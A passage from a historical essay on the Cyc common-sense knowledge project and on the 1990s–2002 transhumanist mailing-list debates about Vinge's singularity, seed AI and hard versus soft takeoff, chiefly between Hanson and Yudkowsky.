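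McCarthy supplied a harder case: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon. A program can infer this if it has rules stating that people react only to events they are aware of, and that a person must be alive and must witness or hear of an event to be aware of it. Wellington was therefore alive after Napoleon's death. The program also needs a rule that a person lives for one continuous stretch of time. Without it, the program could not rule out that Wellington was dead for part of the story.

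The same assertions show that Wellington heard the news, but not why a reader finds this unsurprising. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to know. So the team added an assertion that news of famous people spreads widely, especially to their allies and enemies. They then asked why people pass on news at all, and wrote a hierarchy of human goals that included curiosity and the wish to seem important.

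Such questions could go on indefinitely, but the team reported that the answers soon came down to basic facts about physics and motivation. They also saved work by moving each fact to the most general concept for which it held. Their description of irrigation began as a long account of how water gets to fields. Almost all of it applied to transporting anything, so they moved that part to the concept of transport and kept only a few details, such as pipes and ditches, under irrigation. They could then quickly describe rain as another kind of transport.

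In autumn 1985, encoding an average encyclopedia article still required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number would fall to about 0.1 per article after a few thousand articles. They wrote that if it didn't, they might need another way to organise common sense to keep the knowledge base from growing unmanageably large. This was a good test because it could show that the plan was failing long before the whole encyclopedia was encoded.

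### The language and the ontology

Cyc at first used frames with slots, much as AM and Eurisko had. Adding a fact often meant adding a new kind of slot, because English sentences are less precise than they look. An article on grebes, a family of water birds, described their wings as small. The team found six possible meanings, including small compared with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds, and with the rest of the grebe. The writer had meant that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of other water birds. The team added a separate slot for each meaning.

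Frames worked badly for other facts. For example, the fact that Austin lies between Dallas and San Antonio involves three places and does not belong to any one of them. Frames also made it awkward to state what one country believes another wants, or to make a statement about another statement. So around 1991 the team moved to a version of Cyc's language, CycL, based on predicate calculus, the standard logical notation for statements about "all" and "some". *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) compares the result to a sea of assertions. The old system stored the fact that Fred is Sally's father in Fred's frame, but the new one treats it equally as a fact about Sally, and the engine can reach it from either name.

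In simplified form, a CycL assertion might read:

*For all x, if x is a person, then there exists a y such that y is the mother of x.*

If someone enters a person called Ann, the engine can create a placeholder for Ann's mother and reason about her without knowing who she is. Functions also save work. With a function that means "the liquid form of", nobody has to enter liquid nitrogen as a separate concept.

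In Whitten's count, the ontology had about 30,000 terms by 1995. About 40 percent were categories, such as kinds of objects and events, 15 percent were relations and functions, 15 percent were words, and 15 percent were proper names. Cyc contained the concepts of a capital city and a head of state, but not necessarily the fact that Kathmandu is the capital of Nepal. The team expected to get such facts from ordinary databases.

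### Exceptions and microtheories

Cyc treats most assertions as true by default, much as McCarthy had proposed. Given a question, the engine collects arguments for and against each answer and compares them. If the question is whether a surgeon can see a patient's heart during an operation, the default assertion that people's hearts are not visible supports "no", and the facts of the operation support "yes".

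To choose between them, the engine needs a way to rank arguments. Guha (1990) explains in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc* that the team put the principles for preferring one default to another in the knowledge base itself. They expected to keep changing these principles, and this let them do so without altering the underlying logic.

Early versions of Cyc gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. Lenat later described this as a trap. Nobody knows whether the chance of seeing someone's nose is 0.9998 or 0.9997, but people building expert systems would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Each new number also implied a comparison with hundreds of thousands of others that different people had made up. The team replaced most of the numbers with assertions that one thing is less likely than another, which they needed to enter only where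 the comparison mattered.

Some assertions conflict because they rest on different assumptions, not because one is an exception to the other. For example, you can see people's noses, but in total darkness you can't see anything. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so Cyc keeps such assertions apart in microtheories, smaller collections of assertions that share a set of assumptions. The microtheory containing the assertion about noses assumes adequate light and people who can see. When the engine takes an assertion from one microtheory into another, it adds any assumption that the second does not share, so the assertion becomes "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses". Other microtheories covered weddings, office work and fictional worlds with vampires. Whitten counted over 500 microtheories.

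This meant the knowledge base as a whole did not have to be consistent. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that physicists had worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. But a person still had to notice that seeing noses depends on light, and then write that down. This is much the same problem as having to think of the lid on McCarthy's glass.

### Two levels of reasoning

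An expressive language makes reasoning slow. Suppose the program must show that a collie is an animal, which takes five steps, and 100 rules might apply at each step. A blind search might have to try 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences of rules. But if the program stores the links from collie to dog to mammal and so on, it can follow them almost at once.

*Cyc* (Lenat, Guha, Pittman and colleagues, 1990) describes a system divided into two levels. People write assertions at the "epistemological level", in a language chosen for how much it can express. A translation program converts these into forms suited to the "heuristic level", where special-purpose programs each handle a common kind of problem, such as following links between categories. Someone entering facts about collies doesn't need to know which of these programs will use them.

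Lenat wrote that, in return for speed and a more expressive language, the team gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will find every conclusion that follows from its assertions. Some such compromise was unavoidable, because a reasoner for a general logical language can't be both complete and guaranteed to finish. Without completeness, when Cyc failed to answer a question, the necessary facts might be missing, or the engine might have failed to combine them.

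### A doctor's question, step by step

Lenat and colleagues illustrated the design with a rule from an imaginary medical expert system. If a doctor asks a patient in an interview, "Do you have *x*?", and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has *x*. The rule seems sensible only because people know what an interview is. The program treats the question only as an operation that returns yes, no or unknown, like a laboratory test.

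Patients sometimes lie, of course. The builders could add an exception for drug use, another for insanity in the family, and so on, but they would probably miss some and would have to revise the list as attitudes changed. In Cyc, the person entering the rule first has to say what an interview question is, by finding the right place for it among the existing concepts. The knowledge base can then supply assertions such as these, put here into English:

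1. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying.
2. In querying, *a* communicates a question to *b*, *b* remembers the answer, *b* communicates it to *a*, and *a* remembers what *b* said.
3. Communication requires that the recipient can understand the message and that the sender wants to convey it.
4. Remembering requires that the memory is accurate.
5. An action can fail if any requirement of any of its steps is false.

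The user requests all the ways in which the interview question can fail. The knowledge base has no stored answer, so the engine looks for a way to compute one and finds the fifth assertion. It uses the first two assertions to break the interview question into steps, with the doctor as *a* and the patient as *b*. There are two acts of communication with two requirements each, and two acts of remembering with one each, which makes six requirements. The engine reverses each of them and gets six exceptions to the medical rule:

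- The patient did not understand the question.
- The doctor did not really want to ask it.
- The doctor did not understand the reply.
- The patient did not want to give the true answer.
- The patient remembered wrongly.
- The doctor remembered the reply wrongly.

Further knowledge can remove unlikely exceptions. For example, because doctors provide a service to their patients, the engine can discount the possibility that the doctor did not want to ask. More detailed knowledge would add other exceptions, such as that the patient was deaf and the doctor took silence for "I don't know".

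Whoever wrote the medical rule didn't have to think about lying patients, and the same assertions about communication would work equally well for a police interview or a job application, which was a real advantage over the expert systems of the time. But the six exceptions only list what could go wrong. To judge that a patient who denies heavy drinking should be doubted more than one who reports it, the program would need more assertions about embarrassment, habits and the patient's situation. The example also shows how the design was meant to work, but doesn't measure how well a finished system performed.

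### The argument over logic and meaning

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale who had himself tried to express common sense in logic, turned against that approach in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Supporters of the approach hoped to write down what people know as axioms first and work out the reasoning program later. McDermott argued that this made sense only if much of thinking was deduction, which he no longer believed. Someone who hears a crash in the kitchen and concludes that the cat has broken a vase, for instance, has made a good guess that does not follow logically from what they know.

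McDermott's main targets were other researchers, and Lenat agreed with part of the criticism. Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked colleagues who wanted to "axiomatize the world, and deduce everything". In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc reasoned by comparing arguments rather than by logic in the strict sense, and that the team used formal notation only because it was practical. Comparing arguments helps a system choose between conclusions, but something has to propose them first, and Whitten still described Cyc's engine as deriving new conclusions by deduction. In the original plan, many of the proposed conclusions were supposed to come from analogy. Lenat and colleagues had warned in 1985 that their ideas about analogy might not work on a large scale.

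Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a different objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his reply to a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He thought they had jumped from broad claims about knowledge to a detailed building plan without settling the questions in between, such as what makes a symbol mean anything. Smith argued that a symbol's meaning depends on how and where someone uses it, so connecting it to other symbols can't fix its meaning in advance.

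Microtheories partly address this. Lenat described temporary contexts, which might last only a moment of a conversation, where words such as "now" and "he" have a definite meaning. But something still has to connect the symbols to the actual time and person. Whitten considered what would happen if a robot had a radio link to Cyc. Cyc had plenty of assertions about space, but it had no sensors and no representation of where it was, so it could not have controlled the robot without much more work. Lenat and Feigenbaum had accepted this limit. They wanted Cyc to know enough about seeing and moving to reason about people who do both, but did not plan to make it see or move.

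A program that checks a personnel database has little need to perceive anything, because people have already connected the names in it to employees. Smith's objection is much stronger for a machine that is supposed to do its own experiments, as Cyc eventually was.

### Was content the bottleneck?

Lenat and Guha described Cyc at length in their 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a group of reviews of the book, in which critics questioned the project's foundations and asked for better evidence of what the system could do. Guha and Lenat replied that AI had plenty of ideas about representation and reasoning, and that the bottleneck was the lack of a large body of knowledge to apply them to.

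Copeland (1997), in *CYC*, thought they had moved on too quickly. He examined their treatment of four old problems: the nature of substances, causality, reasoning with inconsistent beliefs, and the frame problem, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. He called their solutions "disappointingly weak" and thought Lenat had underestimated how difficult the problems were.

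The Cyc team used partial solutions and did not claim to have general ones. They had several models of time, for example, and chose whichever suited the case. Engineers often work this way, and it is reasonable for applications in which someone can check that the common cases are covered. It is harder to defend as a route to human-level understanding, because the Breadth Hypothesis was about coping with situations that nobody had foreseen, where a collection of partial models is most likely to have gaps. Copeland also notes that, by Lenat's account, the team spent its first five years mainly on the ontology. The 1985 plan had allowed only until 1988 for the whole first phase, so content was evidently not the only thing holding the project up.

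Others thought a machine could learn the content. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the false hopes of researchers who wanted an elegant solution. They wrote that evolution has given infants brains and senses already suited to learning, even though infants might seem to learn from nothing. They also argued that running many processors in parallel would not help much with most difficult problems. A million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and its results determine which one to try next.

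That argument concerns how fast a machine can search or experiment, and it does not show that a network couldn't learn common sense from existing examples. Lenat later made a more direct argument, using the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." "They" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat claimed that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such cases, while a few facts about police and demonstrators make them trivial. A program that only counted neighbouring words would do poorly on them, but it was still an open question whether a more powerful learner could extract the necessary facts from text.

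### Cyc after ten years

In 1995 Lenat reported that the project had taken a person-century and produced about a million hand-written axioms using about 100,000 concepts. The plan had worked in the sense that the team wrote about 10,000 axioms per person-year, some forty times the rate at which the PUFF team had extracted rules from a lung specialist.

It is harder to say how close this brought Cyc to its goal. In 1990 Lenat, Guha and colleagues had described a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms, and a million is one percent of that. The earlier target of a million frames is not directly comparable, because one frame holds many facts. In 1995 Lenat said the team had meant to write a million axioms by hand before reading and machine learning took over. Whitten, using information from the team, counted only 400,000 "significant" assertions that year, of which fewer than 30,000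 were if-then rules.

Lenat considered such totals misleading, and he had a point. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and the team used one assertion to state that any two are normally unrelated unless one is a special case of the other. Otherwise they would have needed something like a million separate assertions, such as that surgeons are rarely masons. Whenever someone found a good generalisation, the knowledge base got smaller without losing any knowledge. But if size is a poor measure of progress, a forecast that learning will accelerate at a certain size is hard to check, and a better test is what the system can learn.

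The project was behind schedule. Lenat had expected reading and machine learning to begin taking over from hand entry in the mid-1990s, but people still entered Cyc's knowledge by hand. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was moving towards that transition and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high. By Whitten's account, Cyc could translate some English into CycL, but not reliably enough to learn from news articles, and it could not hold a conversation. MCC's original ten years of funding had been due to end in 1994, and in January 1995 the work moved to a new company, Cycorp.

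Cyc had some working prototypes. One looked for errors in databases, such as an employee whose hiring date came before their date of birth. Another found pictures from descriptions. When Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the project in 1994, he asked this program for someone relaxing, and it found a photograph of men in beachwear holding surfboards. The caption did not have to contain the word "relaxing", because Cyc could connect relaxing with other things the team had entered about the picture.

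Pratt had also brought a long list of everyday questions, and Cyc did much worse on these. The programmer John Nagle commented on Pratt's report in the discussion that followed Whitten's FAQ. He wrote that Cyc behaved as one would expect of an expert system with a few hundred thousand rules, giving a good answer only when those rules easily led to one. He saw no sign that a deeper understanding was developing as the number of rules grew.

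A single outsider's visit is a small test, but few people outside the project had been able to try Cyc at all. The result also did not refute Lenat's theory, which predicted a large improvement only after the knowledge base had passed some critical size. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had written that if connecting Cyc to other AI programs failed to improve them, one possible explanation was that Cyc had not yet passed the "knee of the curve". They did not say how large Cyc would have to be to rule out that explanation.

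## The argument on the transhumanist mailing lists, 1986–2002

While Lenat's team typed common sense into Cyc, transhumanists remained more interested in Eurisko. Many of them had probably read about it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler's popular book on nanotechnology, the proposed technology of building things atom by atom. Drexler argued that machines could do engineering design well before they could pass for human in conversation, and his examples included the fleets and computer chips that Eurisko had designed. He expected such automated engineers to speed up the development of other technologies, including better computers.

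The Extropians were the best-known transhumanist group of the 1990s. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started the journal *Extropy* in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. The list's members, many of them libertarians, discussed life extension, nanotechnology, AI and copying minds into computers.

Cyc also came up on the list in 1996, when one member noted that Cycorp apparently planned to keep most of its knowledge base private and wondered how soon a free one would develop on the web. Eugene Leitl (1996) doubted that anyone would copy Cyc soon, because skilled people had put decades of combined work into it. He thought the inference engine was not especially interesting and that Cyc's power came from "shallow reasoning on a huge database", which would make it "priceless" as an information filter. If he was right, Cycorp could keep the benefits of such a database to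 itself, at least until a rival put in the same work.

### Vinge's singularity and the hardware forecasts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had the most influence on the list's discussions of AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working after it.

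Vinge expected the change to be fast because simulation had sped up progress before. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would speed up progress again, including progress in building better machines. Vinge quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, but thought there were ways to start one other than building a single AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", or people might become superhuman through closer links with computers.

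Vinge's dates came mainly from hardware trends. He described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each factor of ten takes about five years, so a gap of a thousand closes in 15 years and a gap of ten billion in 50. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, hardware might stop improving before it caught up, because nobody would be able to automate the design of ever more complex chips.

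Moravec had reached his estimate by comparing the brain with the retina. In a 1998 version, he estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its equivalent at 100 trillion instructions per second, and expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. In a forecast published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and got an upper bound a thousand times higher by counting the signals that pass between neurons. He expected superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century.

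Such forecasts give a date for the hardware but leave open what program should run on it. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was much more powerful than the brain. Bostrom was more optimistic. He guessed that, given enough hardware, researchers might succeed in as little as a few years by using neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by mutation and selection). He thought classical AI, the tradition Cyc belonged to, was a less likely route.

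### Two weeks in September 1998

Hanson had worked in AI research before he turned to economics, and by 1998 he was a health policy scholar at Berkeley. He complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. He invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, but not Lenat. Thirteen people commented, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

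Hanson began with timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world over the next billion years, but Vinge expected the transformation within a few years of the AI's arrival. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and thought history was evidence against this. Human progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become much faster over the past century without accelerating progress very much.

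Hal Finney, another member, suggested that computers had so far contributed too little of the world's total thinking to make a difference. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate that total and kept growing at their current rate, the total would double only about every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, although it was far faster than the world economy, which took well over a decade to double. In the abstract of a paper from that June, Hanson had predicted that the economy would switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half, though he allowed that some new technology might bring the switch sooner.

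### The seed AI

In his comments on Vinge, More had written that he was sure human-level AI would arrive but doubted it would lead immediately to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, still a teenager, called this the best objection anyone had raised. Trying to answer it had led him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long web document about an AI that could improve itself. He called such a system a seed AI. When he claimed credit for the term in 1999, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

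Yudkowsky described the AI's progress with three quantities. Power is the raw computing speed available to it, efficiency is how much it gets out of that power, and intelligence is what it can do, especially how well it can write code. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, which frees power it can use to become more intelligent still. In a later post, Yudkowsky presumed that with fixed power these gains add up to a finite total. The AI has made a breakthrough if that total is large, but if it is small, the AI is stuck at a bottleneck until people improve its code or give it more power.

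He gave two examples. In one, the first seed AI is so badly written that it needs a hundred times the brain's power to work at all. Once it learns to write code as efficient as the brain, its old abilities need only one percent of the available power, and it can use the other 99 percent to go further. In the other, human programmers write such efficient code that the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It then has no spare power and may have little left to optimise, so it could remain at the human level for years, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

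Yudkowsky expected the AI to stall when it had to understand its own architecture, then improve in a sudden "snap" from below the human level to far above it. He conceded that all people have roughly the same intelligence and that this level might be a barrier for any mind. But he argued that the brain can't redesign itself, so its limits need not apply to a program that can. In his two examples, the outcome depends heavily on how efficient the first code is, which nobody knew. In his summary of 10 September, he placed the snap under the heading "Begin guesses".

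### Would the insights fit on one page?

Yudkowsky's forecast came partly from his view of how AI research advances. In a post of 8 September, he described its history as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures" and named five of the wins. Hanson replied two days later in a thread titled *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. If most progress came from half a dozen big insights, he wrote, someone should be able to write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson thought this was far from true, which suggested to him that AI depended on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to acquire.

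Yudkowsky answered the same day with one sentence for each of his five:

| Big win | What it was | Yudkowsky's insight, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | A speech-understanding program of the 1970s | Let many small procedures read and change shared data, instead of arranging them in a hierarchy |
| David Marr's theory of vision | An account of how the brain gets from images to shapes | Extract simple features from the image, then complex features from the simple ones |
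| Neural networks | Statistical learners made of connected units | Catch a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it |
| Copycat | A program that made analogies between strings of letters | Build an analogy from small links and groups, and let the higher-level ones hold it together |
| Eurisko | Lenat's successor to AM | Heuristics that work in any field also work on heuristics, so they can improve themselves |

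The list fits easily on a page, but Yudkowsky did not claim that reading it would make someone a good AI programmer, as Hanson had said such a page should. He compared his sentences to general relativity, which takes years to understand even though he could state its main idea in two sentences. He considered the list one big insight into a structure made of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones.

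This is a reasonable description of science, and it is compatible with both men's views. Suppose an AI needs one big insight and ten thousand small ones. If the small ones are in textbooks, every competent team has them, and whoever finds the big one gets ahead. If each team has to work out most of the small ones for itself, the big one gives much less of a lead. Who wins therefore depends on which insights competitors already share, as well as on how many are needed.

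Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky had listed Eurisko as a big win but ignored what Lenat had concluded from it. In Hanson's summary, Lenat's conclusion was that researchers had found most of the big wins and now had to collect "lots and lots of small knowledge chunks". Hanson asked how anyone could read Lenat on Cyc and get another impression. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He wrote that Cyc had failed all its major goals and was making little progress, and that Lenat had won with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones. Common-sense knowledge might be important, he wrote, but it obviously could not take the form of a semantic net, a network of concepts joined by labelled links.

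Cyc was behind schedule, but even outright failure could have had more than one explanation. Perhaps intelligence doesn't consist mainly of small pieces of knowledge, or perhaps it does and there are too many for people to type. Hanson could still be right if the second explanation were true. Eurisko is also an awkward example of a big win, because it had stalled too.

Later in the month Hanson wrote, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 23 September, that AI researchers had found the big ideas early and then found fewer and fewer. He added that some later ideas had to wait for faster computers to test them, but that none was big enough to make AI programs ten times more productive on average. Yudkowsky thought he agreed with this as a description of the past and present, but he did not agree that researchers already had all the big ideas they needed for human-level AI.

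John Clark (1998), another list member, thought Hanson had a good point about the page. But he asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights and their rate of discovery increased "astronomically". A billion insights would take a thousand years at a million a year, but less than three years at a million a day. Clark could therefore accept Hanson's view of intelligence and still expect a sudden takeoff. Hanson replied that he would first need an analysis of why the rate should rise so much. Clark also asked how Lenat was getting on with Cyc, since he hadn't heard much about it lately.

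### Easy ideas first

Yudkowsky expected faster discovery because of positive feedback. In an earlier web essay, he had imagined computers as capable as human researchers that took two years to double computer speeds. Running at double speed, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so computer speeds would become infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time it took to double computer speeds. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve that time.

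Speeding up researchers differs from adding more of them because faster researchers can finish one step sooner and start on the next. But factories and physical experiments would not speed up just because the researchers did. Yudkowsky said he had meant the essay only as an illustration of feedback, not as a plausible scenario. He had also written the idea as an equation in which an AI's rate of progress depends on the level it has already reached, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

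Hanson then proposed a more careful model, which Yudkowsky quoted on 27 September, in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself. Each idea either fails or makes the AI 10 percent better. A better AI can test and carry out ideas more quickly, but it will try the easy and promising ones first, so each success takes more work than the last. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems became harder, since this had not happened in similar cases such as computer hardware.

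Suppose, in this model, that every success makes the AI work 10 percent faster. If each success also takes 5 percent more work than the one before, the time per success shrinks by a factor of 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95. Even an endless series of successes would then take only 22 times as long as the first. If each takes 15 percent more work, the time per success grows by a factor of about 1.045, and the fiftieth success takes nearly nine times as long as the first. A small difference in how quickly ideas become harder therefore determines whether progress explodes or slows down, and neither man had a measurement of that rate.

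Yudkowsky was delighted and wrote that this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He accepted that progress on any one list of ideas would slow down, as it had in AM and Eurisko, but he thought a more intelligent AI would write a new list. He compared the AI to someone on a ladder whose arms grow a little longer at each rung. A climber who can reach the next rung may go all the way to the top, but one who can't reach it after a few tries will probably hang there until a person gives them a boost.

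Hanson pointed out that the programmers who design the architecture also have a list of ideas and try the best ones first. On 1 October Yudkowsky answered that he meant levels the AI would reach by changing itself, where each jump in intelligence makes new ideas possible. Hanson's model does leave this out. But Eurisko had written new heuristics for itself and still ran out of useful ones, so an AI that can write a new list won't necessarily write one long enough to reach the next level.

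They also disagreed about who or what would be improving. In the early posts, Hanson had argued that growth is social, with the whole world economy improving together rather than one creature improving itself. Yudkowsky replied that human progress is steady because society contains people of many different abilities. If all physicists had exactly the same brainpower, he argued, they would make no progress on gravity until all of them were Newtons, and would then stay at that level until all of them became Einsteins. He expected an AI to advance in such jumps because it would be a single mind, though he admitted that this was not necessarily true, since a project running many different AIs could progress as smoothly as a society.

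### What would count as evidence?

Hanson tried to find out what kind of evidence Yudkowsky would accept. On 17 September he listed possible comparisons, including the evolution of life, economic growth, human learning, scientific progress and the history of AI research. Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He said that he had written *Coding a Transhuman AI* and did not need to reason from analogies. His hypothesis was that an AI about five times as intelligent as a human would very quickly reach billions of times human intelligence. He wrote that the reasons for believing this were accessible only to people with the technical knowledge.

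Hanson answered that he had enough technical background to follow whatever reasons Yudkowsky offered. He asked for definitions of terms such as "rapidly" and for a measure of intelligence, since computers were already billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested using the income a thinker could earn. He also asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth.

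Yudkowsky had reason to doubt the analogies, because none of Hanson's examples was a program that successfully rewrote itself. But he had also used an analogy himself, comparing the AI's jump to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. Hanson replied that such events had changed the rate of growth without causing an immediate jump in level, and that the number of Cro-Magnons had not increased a hundredfold in a few years. Without analogies, Yudkowsky's case depended on a design that nobody had built. He thought that with a "Manhattan Project" and computing power equal to a brain's, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

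Hanson told Yudkowsky that this sort of confidence was typical of young people who had just started in AI. Yudkowsky replied that he knew, but that they usually had a single idea while he had toolboxes full of them. Hanson compared him to a young gunslinger who hears that most gunslingers die before winter and points out how many guns he has.

Yudkowsky later lowered his estimate of the effort. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than people had thought, and with a much smaller team than a Manhattan Project would need.

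### Vinge places his bets

Vinge joined in on 16 September with a short message that sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. He called it foolish to bet, but ranked the scenarios from most to least likely:

1. a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning large networks of many small computing devices
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and can't manage the complexity of large systems
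3. amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into something like one large organism

Vinge's favourite scenario was fast but did not begin in a single project, so it differed from both Hanson's gradual growth and Yudkowsky's lone seed AI. In a postscript, he added that AI had a high chance of producing a hard takeoff. Hanson was disappointed, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge had strong opinions about the timing but was unwilling to defend them.

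Vinge had explained the second scenario in his replies to the commenters. He imagined a rule, which he did not claim was true, that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this rule, a thousandfold increase in computing power brings only three times the gain of a tenfold increase. He suggested watching how people build large systems. He would bet on the rule if they went on designing every part deliberately, but he thought the singularity was likely on its way if they turned to less predictable methods, closer to biology. In that case, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later.

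### Neural networks on the lists

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether AI needed many small pieces or a few large insights, and neither proposed building intelligence by training one very large neural network. Hanson's model was the slow accumulation of knowledge and design tricks, as in Cyc. Yudkowsky named neural networks as a big win, but in his own design they were components. *Coding a Transhuman AI* had a section on "pattern-catchers", in which neural networks and evolving programs supplied intuitions or helped form symbols. Programmers would design the overall architecture, and the AI would later redesign it.

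The list also had members who studied neural networks, including Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist. In January 2001 Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers knew too little about the brain, and Sandberg asked whether he meant "us connectionists" (researchers who model thinking with neural networks). Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the few who built biologically realistic networks did "cool work". He thought that the others treated the brain as an undifferentiated lump that could learn anything, and that they read humanlike meanings into networks "that an earthworm would sneeze at". Sandberg (2001) did not defend the connectionists. He joked that he was happy not to be in that group, but that his own networks were so small that the sneezing earthworms stumbled on them.

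Sandberg did defend some of the field's history in May 2001. Yudkowsky had written that Minsky and Seymour Papert killed off neural network research in the 1960s by proving that a two-layer network could not compute "one or the other, but not both". (The toy learner in the opening section fails on the word "not" for the same reason.) Sandberg replied that their book, *Perceptrons* (1969), also showed that a three-layer network could compute it. Minsky and Papert had doubted that anyone would find a rule for training such a network. Sandberg thought the book was good science and blamed the other researchers, who "just caved in" instead of looking for the rule.

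Yudkowsky's sentence in the one-page argument about catching a pattern in small trainable elements was correct, but to build a useful network with several layers, researchers also needed backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Yudkowsky himself said that backpropagation was what really brought the field back.

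Sandberg also wrote that neural networks and statistics seemed more alike than people had thought. He expected that the brain's learning mechanisms would turn out to approximate rules that produce good statistical models. If so, researchers could use the same mathematics to study learning in brains and machines. He did not predict that larger networks would become generally intelligent. Bostrom came closer to predicting this, because he expected neural networks to be among the methods that would work once the hardware was powerful enough.

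### Cyc and seed AI, 2001–2002

Interest in Cyc revived in June 2001, when the press reported that Cycorp would release part of it to the public as OpenCyc. One list member expected a disappointment. In *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), the member recalled a 1994 review in which Cyc had not met expectations, and joked that it might look less impressive than a small chatbot that fools people by changing the subject and flirting.

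In July Yudkowsky argued that Cyc did not understand the sentences people typed into it. It could correctly store the fact that a ball is red, but it had no visual system, no image of a typical ball and nothing that connected the symbol "red" to the colour. He accepted that Cyc might understand words such as "before" and "cause", whose meaning lies mostly in how things are connected. Samantha Atkins (2001) replied that, as far as she remembered, Cyc might well understand a ball as a round object that people use in games, and red by its relation to other colours. A machine can use such definitions to answer many questions about balls, but they would not help it find a ball in a photograph.

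In May 2002 Stephen Reed, who worked at Cycorp, posted an inventory of what Cyc had and lacked to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for discussions of the singularity (Reed 2002). Cyc had over 100,000 terms, over 10,000 relations and over a million facts. Reed acknowledged that an average of ten assertions per term was "very far short" of what an AI needs to know about a concept. Cyc could not yet learn from rewards, pursue goals, start tasks on its own or modify its own code, and its grasp of English was not robust.

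Reed nevertheless saw a path from Cyc to a seed AI. Cycorp's researchers "naturally" believed that the knowledge base was the key. They would extend Cyc's vocabulary so that it could describe its own behaviour, then let assertions in the knowledge base control that behaviour, and finally elaborate the behaviour until it became a seed AI. Lenat's original plan for Cyc had also ended in self-improvement, but every change that Eurisko made to its own control loop had caused errors. Reed did not explain how Cyc would avoid such errors, and most of the difficulty was in his last step.

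A month later Reed was preparing to persuade his colleagues to try a design from robotics, in which a program updates its model of the world from sensor data, evaluates whether things are going well, and chooses an action whose effects the sensors then detect. Reed wanted to put Cyc's knowledge and reasoning inside that loop. He warned the list that his colleagues might not agree, because the design was very different from what Cyc did at the time.

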